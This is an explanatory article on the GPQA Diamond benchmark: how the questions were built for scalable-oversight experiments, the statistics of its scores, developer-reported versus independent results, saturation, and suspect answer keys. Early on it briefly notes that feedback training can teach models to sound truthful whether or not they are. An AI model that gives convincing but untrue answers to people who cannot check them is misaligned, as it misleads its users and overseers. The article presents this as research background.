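# How GPQA Diamond became a standard score for frontier AI models

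## What GPQA was built for and how the Diamond questions were chosen

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues, most of them at New York University, published it in November 2023. GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions that had the strongest expert agreement and that most non-experts got wrong. AI developers now quote Diamond scores when they release new models, but Rein and colleagues wrote the questions mainly for experiments on how people can supervise AI systems with more expertise than they have.

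In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and researchers compare models by how many tasks each completes successfully. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein said that models usually do very poorly on a benchmark at first, then developers improve them until scores reach 100%, or whatever lower level the benchmark's errors allow. A benchmark used this way needs only hard tasks and correct answers. An experiment on supervision has further requirements, which explain most of GPQA's design.

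### Supervising a system that knows more than you do

Developers train chat models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that earn high ratings. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. For example, a rater with no medical training who reads two confident accounts of a drug interaction will tend to give the better-written one a higher rating.

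Researchers call the search for a remedy "scalable oversight." *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to give models reliable supervision (labels, reward signals or critiques) that keeps working after they reach broadly human-level performance.

In an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, published by The Transcript Desk as *The AI Progress Chart Everyone Is Misreading*, Rein gave this problem as the reason for getting into evaluation. If models do tasks that would take a person a long time, or that need expertise the person lacks, Rein said, people need some way to stay confident in the outputs. Thinking this through was "a major motivation for GPQA". Rein was speaking years later, but the account matches the GPQA paper's statement that the difficulty of the questions "should enable realistic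 scalable oversight experiments", as quoted in *Safetywashing* (2024), a critical survey of AI safety benchmarks.

### What an oversight experiment needs from its questions

Researchers want to test oversight methods before the systems that will need them exist. To do this, Bowman and colleagues adopted "sandwiching", an approach Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the oversight method being tested to try to get reliable work from the model, without expert help. Once they are satisfied, experts grade the result. Bowman and colleagues give the example of medical advice. A language model is trained on a great deal of medical research, but also on a great deal of debunked research and uninformed chatter. The test is whether a group of non-clinicians can get only sound advice from it without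 consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

When the task is answering questions, the experimenter needs to know the right answers to tell a good oversight method from one that merely makes people feel sure. Bowman and colleagues use a fixed answer key in place of the experts at this stage, as do Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. A key is easier to use than a panel of experts, but the results are only as reliable as the key. If other experts in the field cannot independently reach the same answers, a participant who disagrees with the key may well be right, and the experimenter will count a success as a failure.

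The participants must be unable to answer the questions alone. If they could, a high score would not show that the method had helped them. Bowman and colleagues had this problem when they hired five people for each of two tasks. One person in each group scored far higher unaided than the other four averaged, with 84% against 57% on a set of exam questions and 89% against 49% on a reading task. Both outliers also beat the model, so the researchers left them out of the results.

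The reason participants fail also matters. Careless or hurried people miss many questions that they could answer with an afternoon and a search engine. A useful test therefore needs questions that capable, motivated non-experts get wrong even with plenty of time and access to the web. This is what "Google-proof" means in GPQA's name.

Earlier experiments had mostly created the gap artificially, by hiding information. In the study by Michael and colleagues, which Rein co-led as one of three equal first authors, two debaters had read a science fiction story and a judge had not. The debaters argued for opposite answers to a question about the story and could show the judge short quotations. Judges picked the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser, whom the researchers had assigned the wrong answer half the time. The result was encouraging for debate,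 but the judges could have closed the gap by reading the story. Michael and colleagues list this as a limitation and say they did not know how the finding would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to gaps in reasoning skill. Kenton and colleagues later made the same criticism of this line of work and argued that the gap should ideally come from real differences in capability.

Michael and colleagues recommended that future work use hard questions on many topics, with known correct answers and plausible wrong ones, and skilled judges from outside the field. GPQA, which appeared the same month, closely fits that description, and five of the seven researchers also worked on it.

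### How the authors wrote and tested the questions

Experts wrote the questions, each with four answer options and an explanation of the correct one. Expert validators, who had a PhD in the question's field or were working towards one, then tried to answer them. So did non-expert validators, who were skilled people from other fields and could use the web freely. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, called GPQA a "high-effort benchmark" in Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. His reason was that the experts tested one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists.

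A question can be hard to answer even with a search engine. Suppose a chemist lists the reagents for a four-step synthesis and asks how many distinct hydrogen signals the final product would give in a standard laboratory measurement. A physicist can find relevant pages on every reagent but still has to work out the product of each step from the product of the one before. A mistake at any step leads to one of the wrong options, which the chemist chose with such mistakes in mind.

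The group had some experience with this kind of question-writing. The stories and questions in the debate study came from *QuALITY* (2021), a reading-comprehension dataset whose 22 freelance writers earned bonuses based on how many of their questions were both hard and answerable.

Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) report the first results in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*. Expert validators answered 65% of the main set correctly, or 74% after discounting mistakes they later recognised. Non-experts, who had web access and spent more than 30 minutes on each question, got 34%. Guessing would give 25%. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, got 39%.

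These results suited the intended experiments. After half an hour of searching, the non-experts scored nine points above guessing, and the model was between them and the experts, as sandwiching requires, although only five points above the non-experts. The experts' score is more of a concern, because even when the mistakes they acknowledged are excused, about a quarter of their answers disagreed with the key. Some of those will be errors that the experts never noticed. Others presumably come from questions that were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked, but the scores alone don't show which are which.

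### The 198 Diamond questions

Diamond is a stricter subset of GPQA that the authors chose. According to the *GPQA Diamond* page from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, a question qualified if the expert validators answered it correctly and no more than one of three non-experts did. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe the same rule and specify that both experts had to be right. Of the 448 questions, 198 (44%) qualified.

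This is a sensible way to find sound, hard questions. Agreement between a question's author and two independent experts is decent evidence that the answer key is right, but it is not proof, since a validator can pick the author's answer without being convinced of it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had new experts review Diamond for *FindTheFlaws* and found several disputed questions on which one of the original validators had already recorded a doubt.

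The rule selects questions by the validators' own answers, so the validators' scores on the selected questions are no longer a fair measure of what such people can do, or a fair baseline for comparing models with them. If the rule is read literally, the expert validators score 100% on Diamond, however good they were. A looser version that accepted questions where a validator admitted a mistake would lower that figure but would not remove the bias.

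A made-up example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose half the questions are clear and a suitable expert gets 90% of them right, while the other half are murky and the same expert gets 40% right. The average is 65%, as on the real main set. Two such experts will both get 81% of the clear questions and 16% of the murky ones right, so if only those questions are kept, about 84% of them will be clear. The two validators have a perfect score on the kept questions, but an equally able third expert who had no part in the selection would get about 82%. The rise from 65% to 82% is real, because the kept questions are better. The other 18 points come from the validators' luck, since any question that either of them missed was removed.

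The rule lowers non-experts' scores on Diamond, because it keeps only questions that at most one of the three non-experts got right. That caps their joint score at one in three. If three people guessed on every question, then among the questions that at most one of them got right, one person would be right on half and nobody would be right on the rest. Their joint score would be one in six, or about 17%, while new guessers would get 25% on the same questions. The original validators' results on Diamond therefore exaggerate the gap between experts and non-experts, since the selection raises the experts' scores and lowers the non-experts'. A fair human baseline has to come from people who took no part in choosing the questions.

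Michael and colleagues had faced a version of this problem in their debate study. They used only questions that every untimed reader in an earlier round had answered correctly and most timed readers had not. They still estimated the human ceiling at about 92.5% rather than 100%, after asking their debaters how sound each marked answer was.

Anyone giving Diamond to new participants has to shuffle the answer options, because the source file always lists the correct one first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that its study interface kept the original order. Participants chose the first option 38.2% of the time on Diamond, against 20.9% on other multiple-choice sets, and the paper interprets the difference as a position bias. Since the first option was always correct, 38.2% is also the participants' score, and it is impossible to tell how much of that score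 reflects knowledge.

### How much a score on 198 questions can tell

Each of the 198 Diamond questions is worth about half a percentage point, so a model that moves from 94% to 95% has answered two more questions correctly.

Chance adds a margin to any such score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends thinking of a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar ones that nobody has written down. The score on the draw estimates the score on the pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the miss. For right-or-wrong questions it is

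√( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the share correct and n the number of questions. With n = 198, a score of 50% has a standard error of √(0.25/198), about 3.6 points. At 95% it is √(0.0475/198), about 1.5 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which gives roughly 43% to 57% in the first case and 92% to 98% in the second.

Asking a model each question several times and averaging the results smooths out the model's own inconsistency, but it doesn't remove the effect of chance in which questions were included. The imaginary pool that the questions are treated as a sample from is also somewhat doubtful, since Diamond is what was left after a severe filter. At best, the pool consists of questions that would have passed the same filter, which is narrower than "graduate-level science". More broadly, Rein said in the Machine Learning Street Talk interview that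 error bars from the standard error are good practice but nearly always cover a tiny fraction of the actual uncertainty.

The formula is also less reliable for scores near 100%. On Diamond, a score of 99% would give an interval that extends past 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against intervals of this type for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions, because they rely on an approximation that needs large samples. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for proportions, runs from about 91.0% to 97.3% for a score of 95%. It is slightly lower than the simple formula's interval and extends further below the score than above it.

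Comparing two models is harder than measuring one, because both scores carry error. When only the overall scores are known, the difference between two models near 95% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a gap has to reach roughly nine questions before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Miller advises comparing the models question by question. Models tend to miss the same questions, and the error their scores share cancels out in the difference. If their results correlate at 0.5, Miller's illustrative value, the standard error falls to 1.5 points. This calculation requires each model's answer to every question, which published lists of total scores don't include.

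## Scores reported by developers and checked by outsiders

In March 2024, four months after GPQA appeared, Anthropic featured it prominently in the launch of Claude 3. The abstract of Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* lists GPQA first among the benchmarks on which Claude 3 Opus had set a new record. Opus scored 50.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 35.7%, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3 Models, Highlighting Opus and Its Near-Human Capabilities* (2024). That comparison used an old version of GPT-4, and a commenter in *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, an online discussion of the launch, pointed out that nobody had tested later versions on GPQA. That June, Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3 Addendum* reported a score of 48.0% for the newer GPT-4 Turbo, about two points below Opus.

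The largest jump came in September 2024, when OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (2025) reported 84.0% the following spring, and by November 2025 Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported 93.8%, which left little room for improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from about September 2026, reports 96.0% for that model, and the independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured it at 96.3% in its *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*.

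| Date | Model | Score | Measured by | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | GPT-4 | 39% | Rein and colleagues | GPQA as a whole, not only Diamond |
| Mar 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 50.4% | Anthropic | Written reasoning, no worked examples |
| Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.4% | Anthropic | Written reasoning, no worked examples |
| Sep 2024 | o1 | 77.3% | OpenAI | Single attempt, longest thinking setting |
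| Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% | Google | Single attempt |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 93.8% | Google | Extended-thinking mode |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI | Prompts modelled on the GPQA paper's |
| c. Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | OpenAI | Best result at any effort setting |
| c. Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis | "Xhigh" effort setting |

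### OpenAI's experts and the meaning of "PhD-level"

OpenAI trained o1 through reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning about each question. OpenAI reported single-attempt accuracy of 77.3% for o1 on Diamond, compared with 50.6% for its earlier model GPT-4o. The score rose from 59.5% to 92.8% in physics and from 40.2% to 64.7% in chemistry, but only from 61.6% to 69.2% in biology.

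The subject scores are less precise than the total. OpenAI's percentages are consistent with a split of 86 physics, 93 chemistry and 19 biology questions, which gives o1's scores standard errors of about 3, 5 and 11 points, respectively. Chance can't explain the gap between physics and chemistry, but the gain in biology amounts to one or two questions.

OpenAI also recruited people with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and reported that o1 was the first model to beat them. These experts appear to have scored about 70%. *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (OpenAI, 2025) gives an "expert baseline of 70%", but doesn't specify which experts it means. In the o1 announcement, OpenAI did not state how many people took part, how long they had or whether they could search the web. If each question got one expert answer and the two scores' errors were independent, o1's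 lead of seven points would be about 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but could be luck. A question-by-question comparison might have settled it. The best models now lead that baseline by about 26 points, which is too much to be luck.

OpenAI's experts are a better baseline than GPQA's original validators because they had no part in choosing the questions. The validators' 65% comes from a larger, less strictly filtered set of questions than Diamond, but Artificial Analysis shows it beside its Diamond results, as if the validators had scored 65% on Diamond's 198 questions.

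The gap between that 65% and the new experts' 70% doesn't show which group was better, because the two groups answered different sets of questions. They may also have differed in how much time they had, how hard they tried or how close the questions were to their specialities. Human scores, like models' scores, depend on test conditions, and OpenAI published few of those conditions.

OpenAI's claim that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" could be supported only in the sense that o1 had answered more of these multiple-choice questions correctly than a particular group of PhD holders had. The comparison was with the group's average across three fields that hardly anyone masters together, so it doesn't establish that o1 beat the experts in each field. Its 64.7% in chemistry was below the experts' overall score, which could mean that chemists outperformed it or that the chemistry questions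 were harder for everyone. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was not "more capable than a PhD in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve.

People earn a PhD mainly by doing research, and a four-option question tests little of that. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA but 25% on the research part of FrontierScience, its own benchmark. That part has 60 tasks written by PhD scientists, each marked out of ten, with seven points needed to pass. The 25% isn't evidence that GPT-5.2 was worse than a PhD holder, because OpenAI gave no human score and had thrown out some tasks that its own models could already do. But a model's GPQA score is evidently a poor guide to how it will do on longer, open-ended scientific work.

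### Why one model gets several scores

Scores vary partly with the number of attempts. In a majority vote, the tester asks the model each question many times and scores its most common answer. With 64 samples per question, OpenAI raised GPT-4o's score from 50.6% to 56.1%, but o1's only from 77.3% to 78.0%. Voting removes scattered mistakes, so a model that makes the same mistake nearly every time gains almost nothing. (OpenAI also lists 78.3% for o1-preview, the version released first, but the subject scores add up to 147 correct answers, or 74.2%, so the 78.3% is probably a misprint.) Anthropic raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score more, from 59.4% to 67.2%, by combining a vote over 32 samples with five worked examples in the prompt. Its figures don't separate the two effects.

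Mixing single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores can reverse a ranking. In Google's comparison from March 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.0% on single attempts and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 78.2%. With multiple attempts, Claude scored 84.8%. Google listed the two kinds of score in separate rows, but anyone who copied each model's highest number would have put Claude ahead of Gemini.

Thinking time can matter even more. On Vals AI's leaderboard, xAI's Grok 4 Fast scored 85.35% with reasoning on and 62.12% with it off. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was about six points. Thinking time probably also explains why Vals AI's score for o1, 73.23%, was lower than OpenAI's, which used the longest thinking setting. For GPT-4o, which has no such setting, Vals AI got 50.25%, almost exactly OpenAI's figure.

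More thinking doesn't always raise scores that are already this high. Artificial Analysis measured 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra at the "xhigh" setting and 96.1% at "max". OpenAI reports the best score at any setting, which tends to overstate performance slightly, because the highest of several noisy measurements is more likely to be a lucky one. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* instead averages several trials on small benchmarks. It also takes most rivals' scores from the rivals' own publications, so a single launch table can combine scores measured under several companies' test conditions.

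Scores can also depend on the wording of the prompt and the method of reading the answer. Vals AI uses one prompt with no examples and another with five worked examples. It asks the model to finish with "The correct answer is" and the answer in brackets, and a program searches the response for a few similar phrases followed by a letter in brackets. A correct response that ends with "so it must be C" gets no credit. Problems like this may explain some odd results on the leaderboard. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 34.85%, while Mistral Small, an older and smaller model from February 2024, scored 50.76%. A formatting problem or answers cut off by a length limit seem more likely causes than weaker scientific knowledge, though Vals AI doesn't explain the result.

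Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a different set-up, in which models get no worked examples. The company sets the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero for non-reasoning models and higher for reasoning models. When it runs a question several times, it averages the scores rather than grading the most common answer.

Safety filters have recently made scores harder to interpret. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, blocks some biology and chemistry requests, and testers can have Claude Opus 4.8 answer those instead. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks across its whole set of benchmarks, mostly on science questions such as GPQA's. Vals AI's 93.18% for Fable 5 includes answers from Opus 4.8, so it measures the two models together. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports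 that the score drops to 55.56% if the blocked questions count as failures. That lower score fairly describes what a user without the fallback would get, but it is nearly useless as a measure of the model's knowledge of science.

### Whether developers' own figures hold up

Developers choose their own test conditions and have an interest in high scores. Epoch AI therefore compared published Diamond scores for eight models with scores from its own runs. For each developer, it selected the best model it had tested itself.

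| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference | Epoch AI's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 2.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 2.7 |
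| Mistral Large | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 | 2.7 |

For each model, Epoch AI ran a z-test, which divides the difference between the developer's score and Epoch AI's own by the standard error. A result beyond ±1.96 would be significant at the 5% level. None was, and the results furthest from zero were 1.0 for Llama 4 Maverick and −1.0 for Mistral Large. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

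The test cannot reliably detect small exaggerations. With these standard errors, a published score would have to be off by roughly four to six points to register. If a developer inflated a score by two points and the standard error was 2.7, the test would detect it only about one time in nine.

The standard errors are also too large for comparing Epoch AI's scores with the developers'. They are close to what the formula for a random draw of 198 questions gives (3.1 points for Claude Opus 4.1, where Epoch AI lists 3.2). That formula allows for luck in the choice of questions, but Epoch AI and the developers used the same 198, so only variation between runs and differences in set-up can make their scores differ.

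Taken together, the seven scores that developers reported themselves average 1.1 points higher than Epoch AI's, and six of the seven are higher. If the differences were pure chance around zero, an average that far from zero would occur only about 2% of the time. However, seven hand-picked models are a weak basis for that calculation. Mistral had not published a GPQA score for Mistral Large, so Epoch AI used a third party's result that the company had endorsed. Including that model lowers the average difference to 0.7 points, which could easily be chance.

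A real one-point difference wouldn't necessarily mean that developers inflate their scores. Developers know which settings suit their models, and Epoch AI's set-up may produce slightly low scores. Vals AI's leaderboard allows a partial check because it also includes GPT-5, Llama 4 Maverick, Grok 4 and Qwen 3. The developers' scores for these four models exceed Epoch AI's by 1.2 points on average, but Vals AI's by only 0.2. However, Vals AI's scores for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an early Gemini 2.5 Pro are about three points below those in Google's March 2025 comparison. Differences of one to three points between testers seem normal, and this evidence isn't enough to attribute them to dishonesty.

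Epoch AI also found no evidence that developers had reported majority-vote scores without disclosing it. This is fairly reassuring for older models, since voting raised GPT-4o's score by more than five points, and several gains of that size would probably have shown up. For a model like o1, which gained less than one point, the effect would be too small to detect this way or to matter much.

### The latest scores, and why developers used the test

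The leading scores are now very close together. GPT-6 Astra is first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard with 96.3%, or about 191 of 198 questions correct, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%. Vals AI, which no longer runs the test on new models, had Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on 1 September 2026 with 95.45%, then GPT-5.6 Sol with 95.20% and Grok 4.6 with 94.70%. The gap between first and third was about one and a half questions. Developers report scores in the same range. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 Sol 94.6%, slightly less than Vals AI does.

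OpenAI gave some of its reasons for using GPQA Diamond in the o1 announcement. It wrote that leading models did so well on two older mathematics benchmarks, MATH and GSM8K, that the tests no longer distinguished between them. It described Diamond as a difficult test of scientific expertise and recruited the PhD holders to compare models with people. Anthropic gave no reason in its abstract for putting GPQA first.

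Other reasons are likely, but they are inferred. In early 2024 the best models got about half the questions right, so there was plenty of room to show progress. The test is also cheap to run, at less than $20 for one pass through all 198 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, based on the prices and response lengths that Vals AI lists, and a program can mark the answers. Once several companies had published scores, a new launch without one would have left a gap in the comparison. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared leading, mid-sized and Indian models on general reasoning and knowledge. Of the seven benchmarks it used for this, only Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond had a score for every group, and it singled out Diamond as the common measure.

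The habit of reporting Diamond scores at launch is weakening. OpenAI still included Diamond in its launch results for GPT-6 Astra, but the benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* omits it, as does Google DeepMind's comparison for Gemini 4. Companies may still run the test without advertising the result. Anthropic's June 2026 technical report on Claude Fable 5 has a section on GPQA Diamond.

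## Saturation and errors in the answer key

Readers could draw three conclusions from a top score of about 96% on GPQA Diamond: that models beat human experts on these questions, that the test can no longer rank the best models, and that the questions models still miss have wrong answers in the key. Each conclusion needs its own evidence. OpenAI's o1 outscored the company's panel of PhD holders in September 2024, but the test still distinguished new models from old ones for more than a year afterwards. Even when the best models score nearly the same, they may be missing hard questions whose marked answers are correct.

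### How tightly the top scores cluster

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the maximum the benchmark allows. If the top models are indistinguishable but score lower, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated. The definition leaves out human performance because good human baselines are rare and models can still differ from one another after surpassing them.

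Their saturation index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores, so R is the gap measured in standard errors. The index is 1 when the top five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as they spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call 0.9 and above "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high" and 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate".

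The number m is where the judgement comes in. In an ordinary standard error it would be the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number by default, which turns Diamond's 198 questions into about 14. The choice makes a large difference to the result:

| Top five scores | m | SE (points) | R | Index | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87.7% to 82.9% (Akhtar and colleagues' data) | 14 | 13.3 | 0.36 | 0.88 | High |
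| 87.7% to 82.9% (Akhtar and colleagues' data) | 198 | 3.6 | 1.35 | 0.16 | Low |
| 95.45% to 93.94% (Vals AI, September 2026) | 14 | 8.4 | 0.18 | 0.97 | Very high |
| 95.45% to 93.94% (Vals AI, September 2026) | 198 | 2.3 | 0.67 | 0.64 | Moderate |

The study uses the square root of the number of test items so that benchmarks of very different sizes can share a scale. Its 60 benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the full counts, the largest would have standard errors so small that almost any gap would look meaningful. The square root is not an estimate of how much information Diamond contains, and for one benchmark on its own, the full count of 198 is the more natural choice.

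Akhtar and colleagues tested how much this choice affects the results. Using full counts barely changed the order of the benchmarks (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category, so the labels are much less trustworthy than the ranking. By either method, Diamond became more saturated between the two sets of scores in the table, and the gap of three questions on Vals AI's leaderboard could easily be due to chance. The usual threshold for a significant difference, an R of 1.96, corresponds to an index of only about 0.02, so the top models can be indistinguishable even on a benchmark whose saturation counts as "low".

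The index treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it measures how closely the models' scores cluster but not how much room is left for improvement. LiveBench, another benchmark in the study, gets 0.99 although its best models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation. Diamond's leading models score much closer to 100%, but their distance from the real ceiling depends on how many answers in the key are wrong.

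Akhtar and colleagues' entry for GPQA Diamond lists no known problems with the dataset, although Recchia and colleagues had already published disputed questions from it in 2025. The entry also gives the number of questions as 564, which matches neither Diamond's 198 nor GPQA's 448. With 564 questions, the default index would be 0.80 instead of 0.88, so the mistake doesn't change the category.

### Which benchmarks saturate

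Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. The share rose from 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old to 54.5% among those more than five years old. That trend was not statistically significant on its own, but when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, age and the number of test items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of items is partly built into the index, because more items reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

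According to the study's abstract, expert curation makes benchmarks more resistant to saturation, but keeping test data private does not. The evidence for both findings is weaker than this suggests. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and a few, such as ARC-AGI, have lasted for years. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, and the study could not fully separate the effects of age and curation. The finding on privacy rests on four private benchmarks, compared with 56 public ones, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Private benchmarks can still saturate as models get better at the subject, even if developers cannot train on the answers.

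Diamond's multiple-choice format probably did not cause its saturation, since multiple-choice benchmarks were no more saturated than ones with open-ended answers. Its small size is a more likely cause. Having experts write the questions may have delayed saturation, but it still happened within three years.

### The noise ceiling

A model with perfect knowledge would score below 100% on a test with errors in its answer key. If ten of Diamond's 198 marked answers were wrong, the model would be marked wrong on those ten questions and score 188, or 94.9%. The noise ceiling is the score expected from perfect knowledge, given such errors. Ambiguous questions lower it too, by about half a question each when two answers are equally defensible.

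GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% means that its answers differed from the key on about seven questions. More than seven keys could still be wrong, because the model may have matched some of the wrong ones. It could have done so by luck, since a blind guess matches any key one time in four, or by making the same mistake as the person who wrote the question. A mistake that got past the writer and two expert validators could well be common in the textbooks and papers that models learn from. The model might also have seen the key during training. If ten keys were wrong, a model that matched three of them and answered every other question correctly would score 96.5%, which is higher than the score of a model that knew all the correct answers.

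The score doesn't establish a minimum number of errors in the answer key either, because all seven disagreements could be the model's own mistakes. Someone has to check the individual questions to find out whether the benchmark is at fault. According to Akhtar and colleagues, OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, and found that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected working code.

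### Questions on which stronger models reject the key

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for suspicious keys in seven benchmarks, including Diamond, using the answers of 114 models released between 2023 and 2026. Item response theory is a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the version they used, the probability that a model matches the key on a question is

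c + (d − c) · σ( a(θ − b) )

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as ability increases. A very weak model matches the key with probability c, and an extremely strong one with probability d.

On a sound question, d should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if 0 fitted better. On a flagged question, stronger models are less likely to match the key, possibly because the key is wrong.

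Land and Bikel analysed 165 of the 198 Diamond questions and flagged six, or 3.6%, as possible errors in the answer key. They had no experts to settle such specialised questions, so they treated GPQA's key as correct throughout and describe the six as false positives. They suggest that weak models were guessing on these questions while strong ones all chose the same plausible wrong option. This is quite possible, because the question-writers designed the wrong options to be tempting. But Land and Bikel assumed that the key was correct, so their study cannot show that the six answers are right.

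The evidence is much stronger for some of the six questions than for others. Land and Bikel report how much better the second version fits each question, averaged over models. The largest value is 0.136, which means the combined answers of 114 independent models would be about five million times as likely under the second version as under the first. The smallest is 0.004, which would make them only about 1.6 times as likely. The real figures are less extreme because models share training data and make similar mistakes, but the pattern is still clear for three of the questions and faint for the other three.

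The two most strongly flagged questions depend on professional judgement, and experienced people could disagree about either. One asks what a chemist should do before simulating how a drug binds to its target, and the other asks which of several data-handling problems most often cause hard-to-spot errors in genomics. The third question asks for the ratio of silicon atoms in two stars, and the answer strong models tend to give is about a third of the one in the key. An astronomer could presumably settle it with a calculation.

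Land and Bikel used GPT-5.4 as a judge, and across the seven benchmarks it classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of opinion, compared with 3% of the rest. The 81% is not a reliable estimate for the six flagged items in Diamond, because most items in the other benchmarks are much easier to check, and the judge is itself a strong model that may share the other models' errors. The method can also miss a bad key if strong models agree with its wrong answer.

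At the same rate, the full set of 198 would contain about seven suspect questions, the same as the number on which GPT-6 Astra's answers don't match the key. This may be a coincidence, since a total score doesn't show which questions the model missed. Anyone with the model's answers could easily check whether they are the same questions. It would also be easy to compare Land and Bikel's six with the questions that Recchia and colleagues' experts disputed.

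### Contamination

Diamond's questions and answers have been public since 2023, so they could easily have got into training data. Akhtar and colleagues list contamination as a known problem for MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, but not for Diamond. Their Diamond entry leaves out other information too, so the omission is only weak evidence that Diamond is uncontaminated.

The six suspect questions provide better evidence about whether models memorised the answer key. A model that had memorised the whole key would match it on those questions too, whether or not the marked answers were right, but stronger models tend to match it less often. Wholesale memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the high scores of most strong models in Land and Bikel's study. The large effect of thinking time on some models' scores is also evidence against it, since recalling a letter shouldn't take much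 reasoning. Neither finding rules out partial contamination, in which a model has seen some of the questions or discussions of them, and a few memorised answers would be enough to reorder models that are three questions apart.

Wrong keys can serve as a test for contamination, because a model has few legitimate ways to match them. Land and Bikel found that one model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the suspected errors in benchmarks of human preferences, while similar models agreed with 38%. They consider this consistent with contamination or excessive tuning to the benchmark, but they could not inspect the training data. The same test on Diamond would first require experts to confirm some wrong keys, and with six candidates it would be very small.

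### The case for retiring the test, and what it can still do

Epoch AI's May 2026 essay *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* presents GPQA as the typical example of an obsolete benchmark design, with text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can do within several hours. It says GPQA has had "remarkable staying power" but calls it "clearly saturated". It proposes dropping at least one of these design features, for example by using images, much longer tasks, work that only people can grade, or problems no human has solved.

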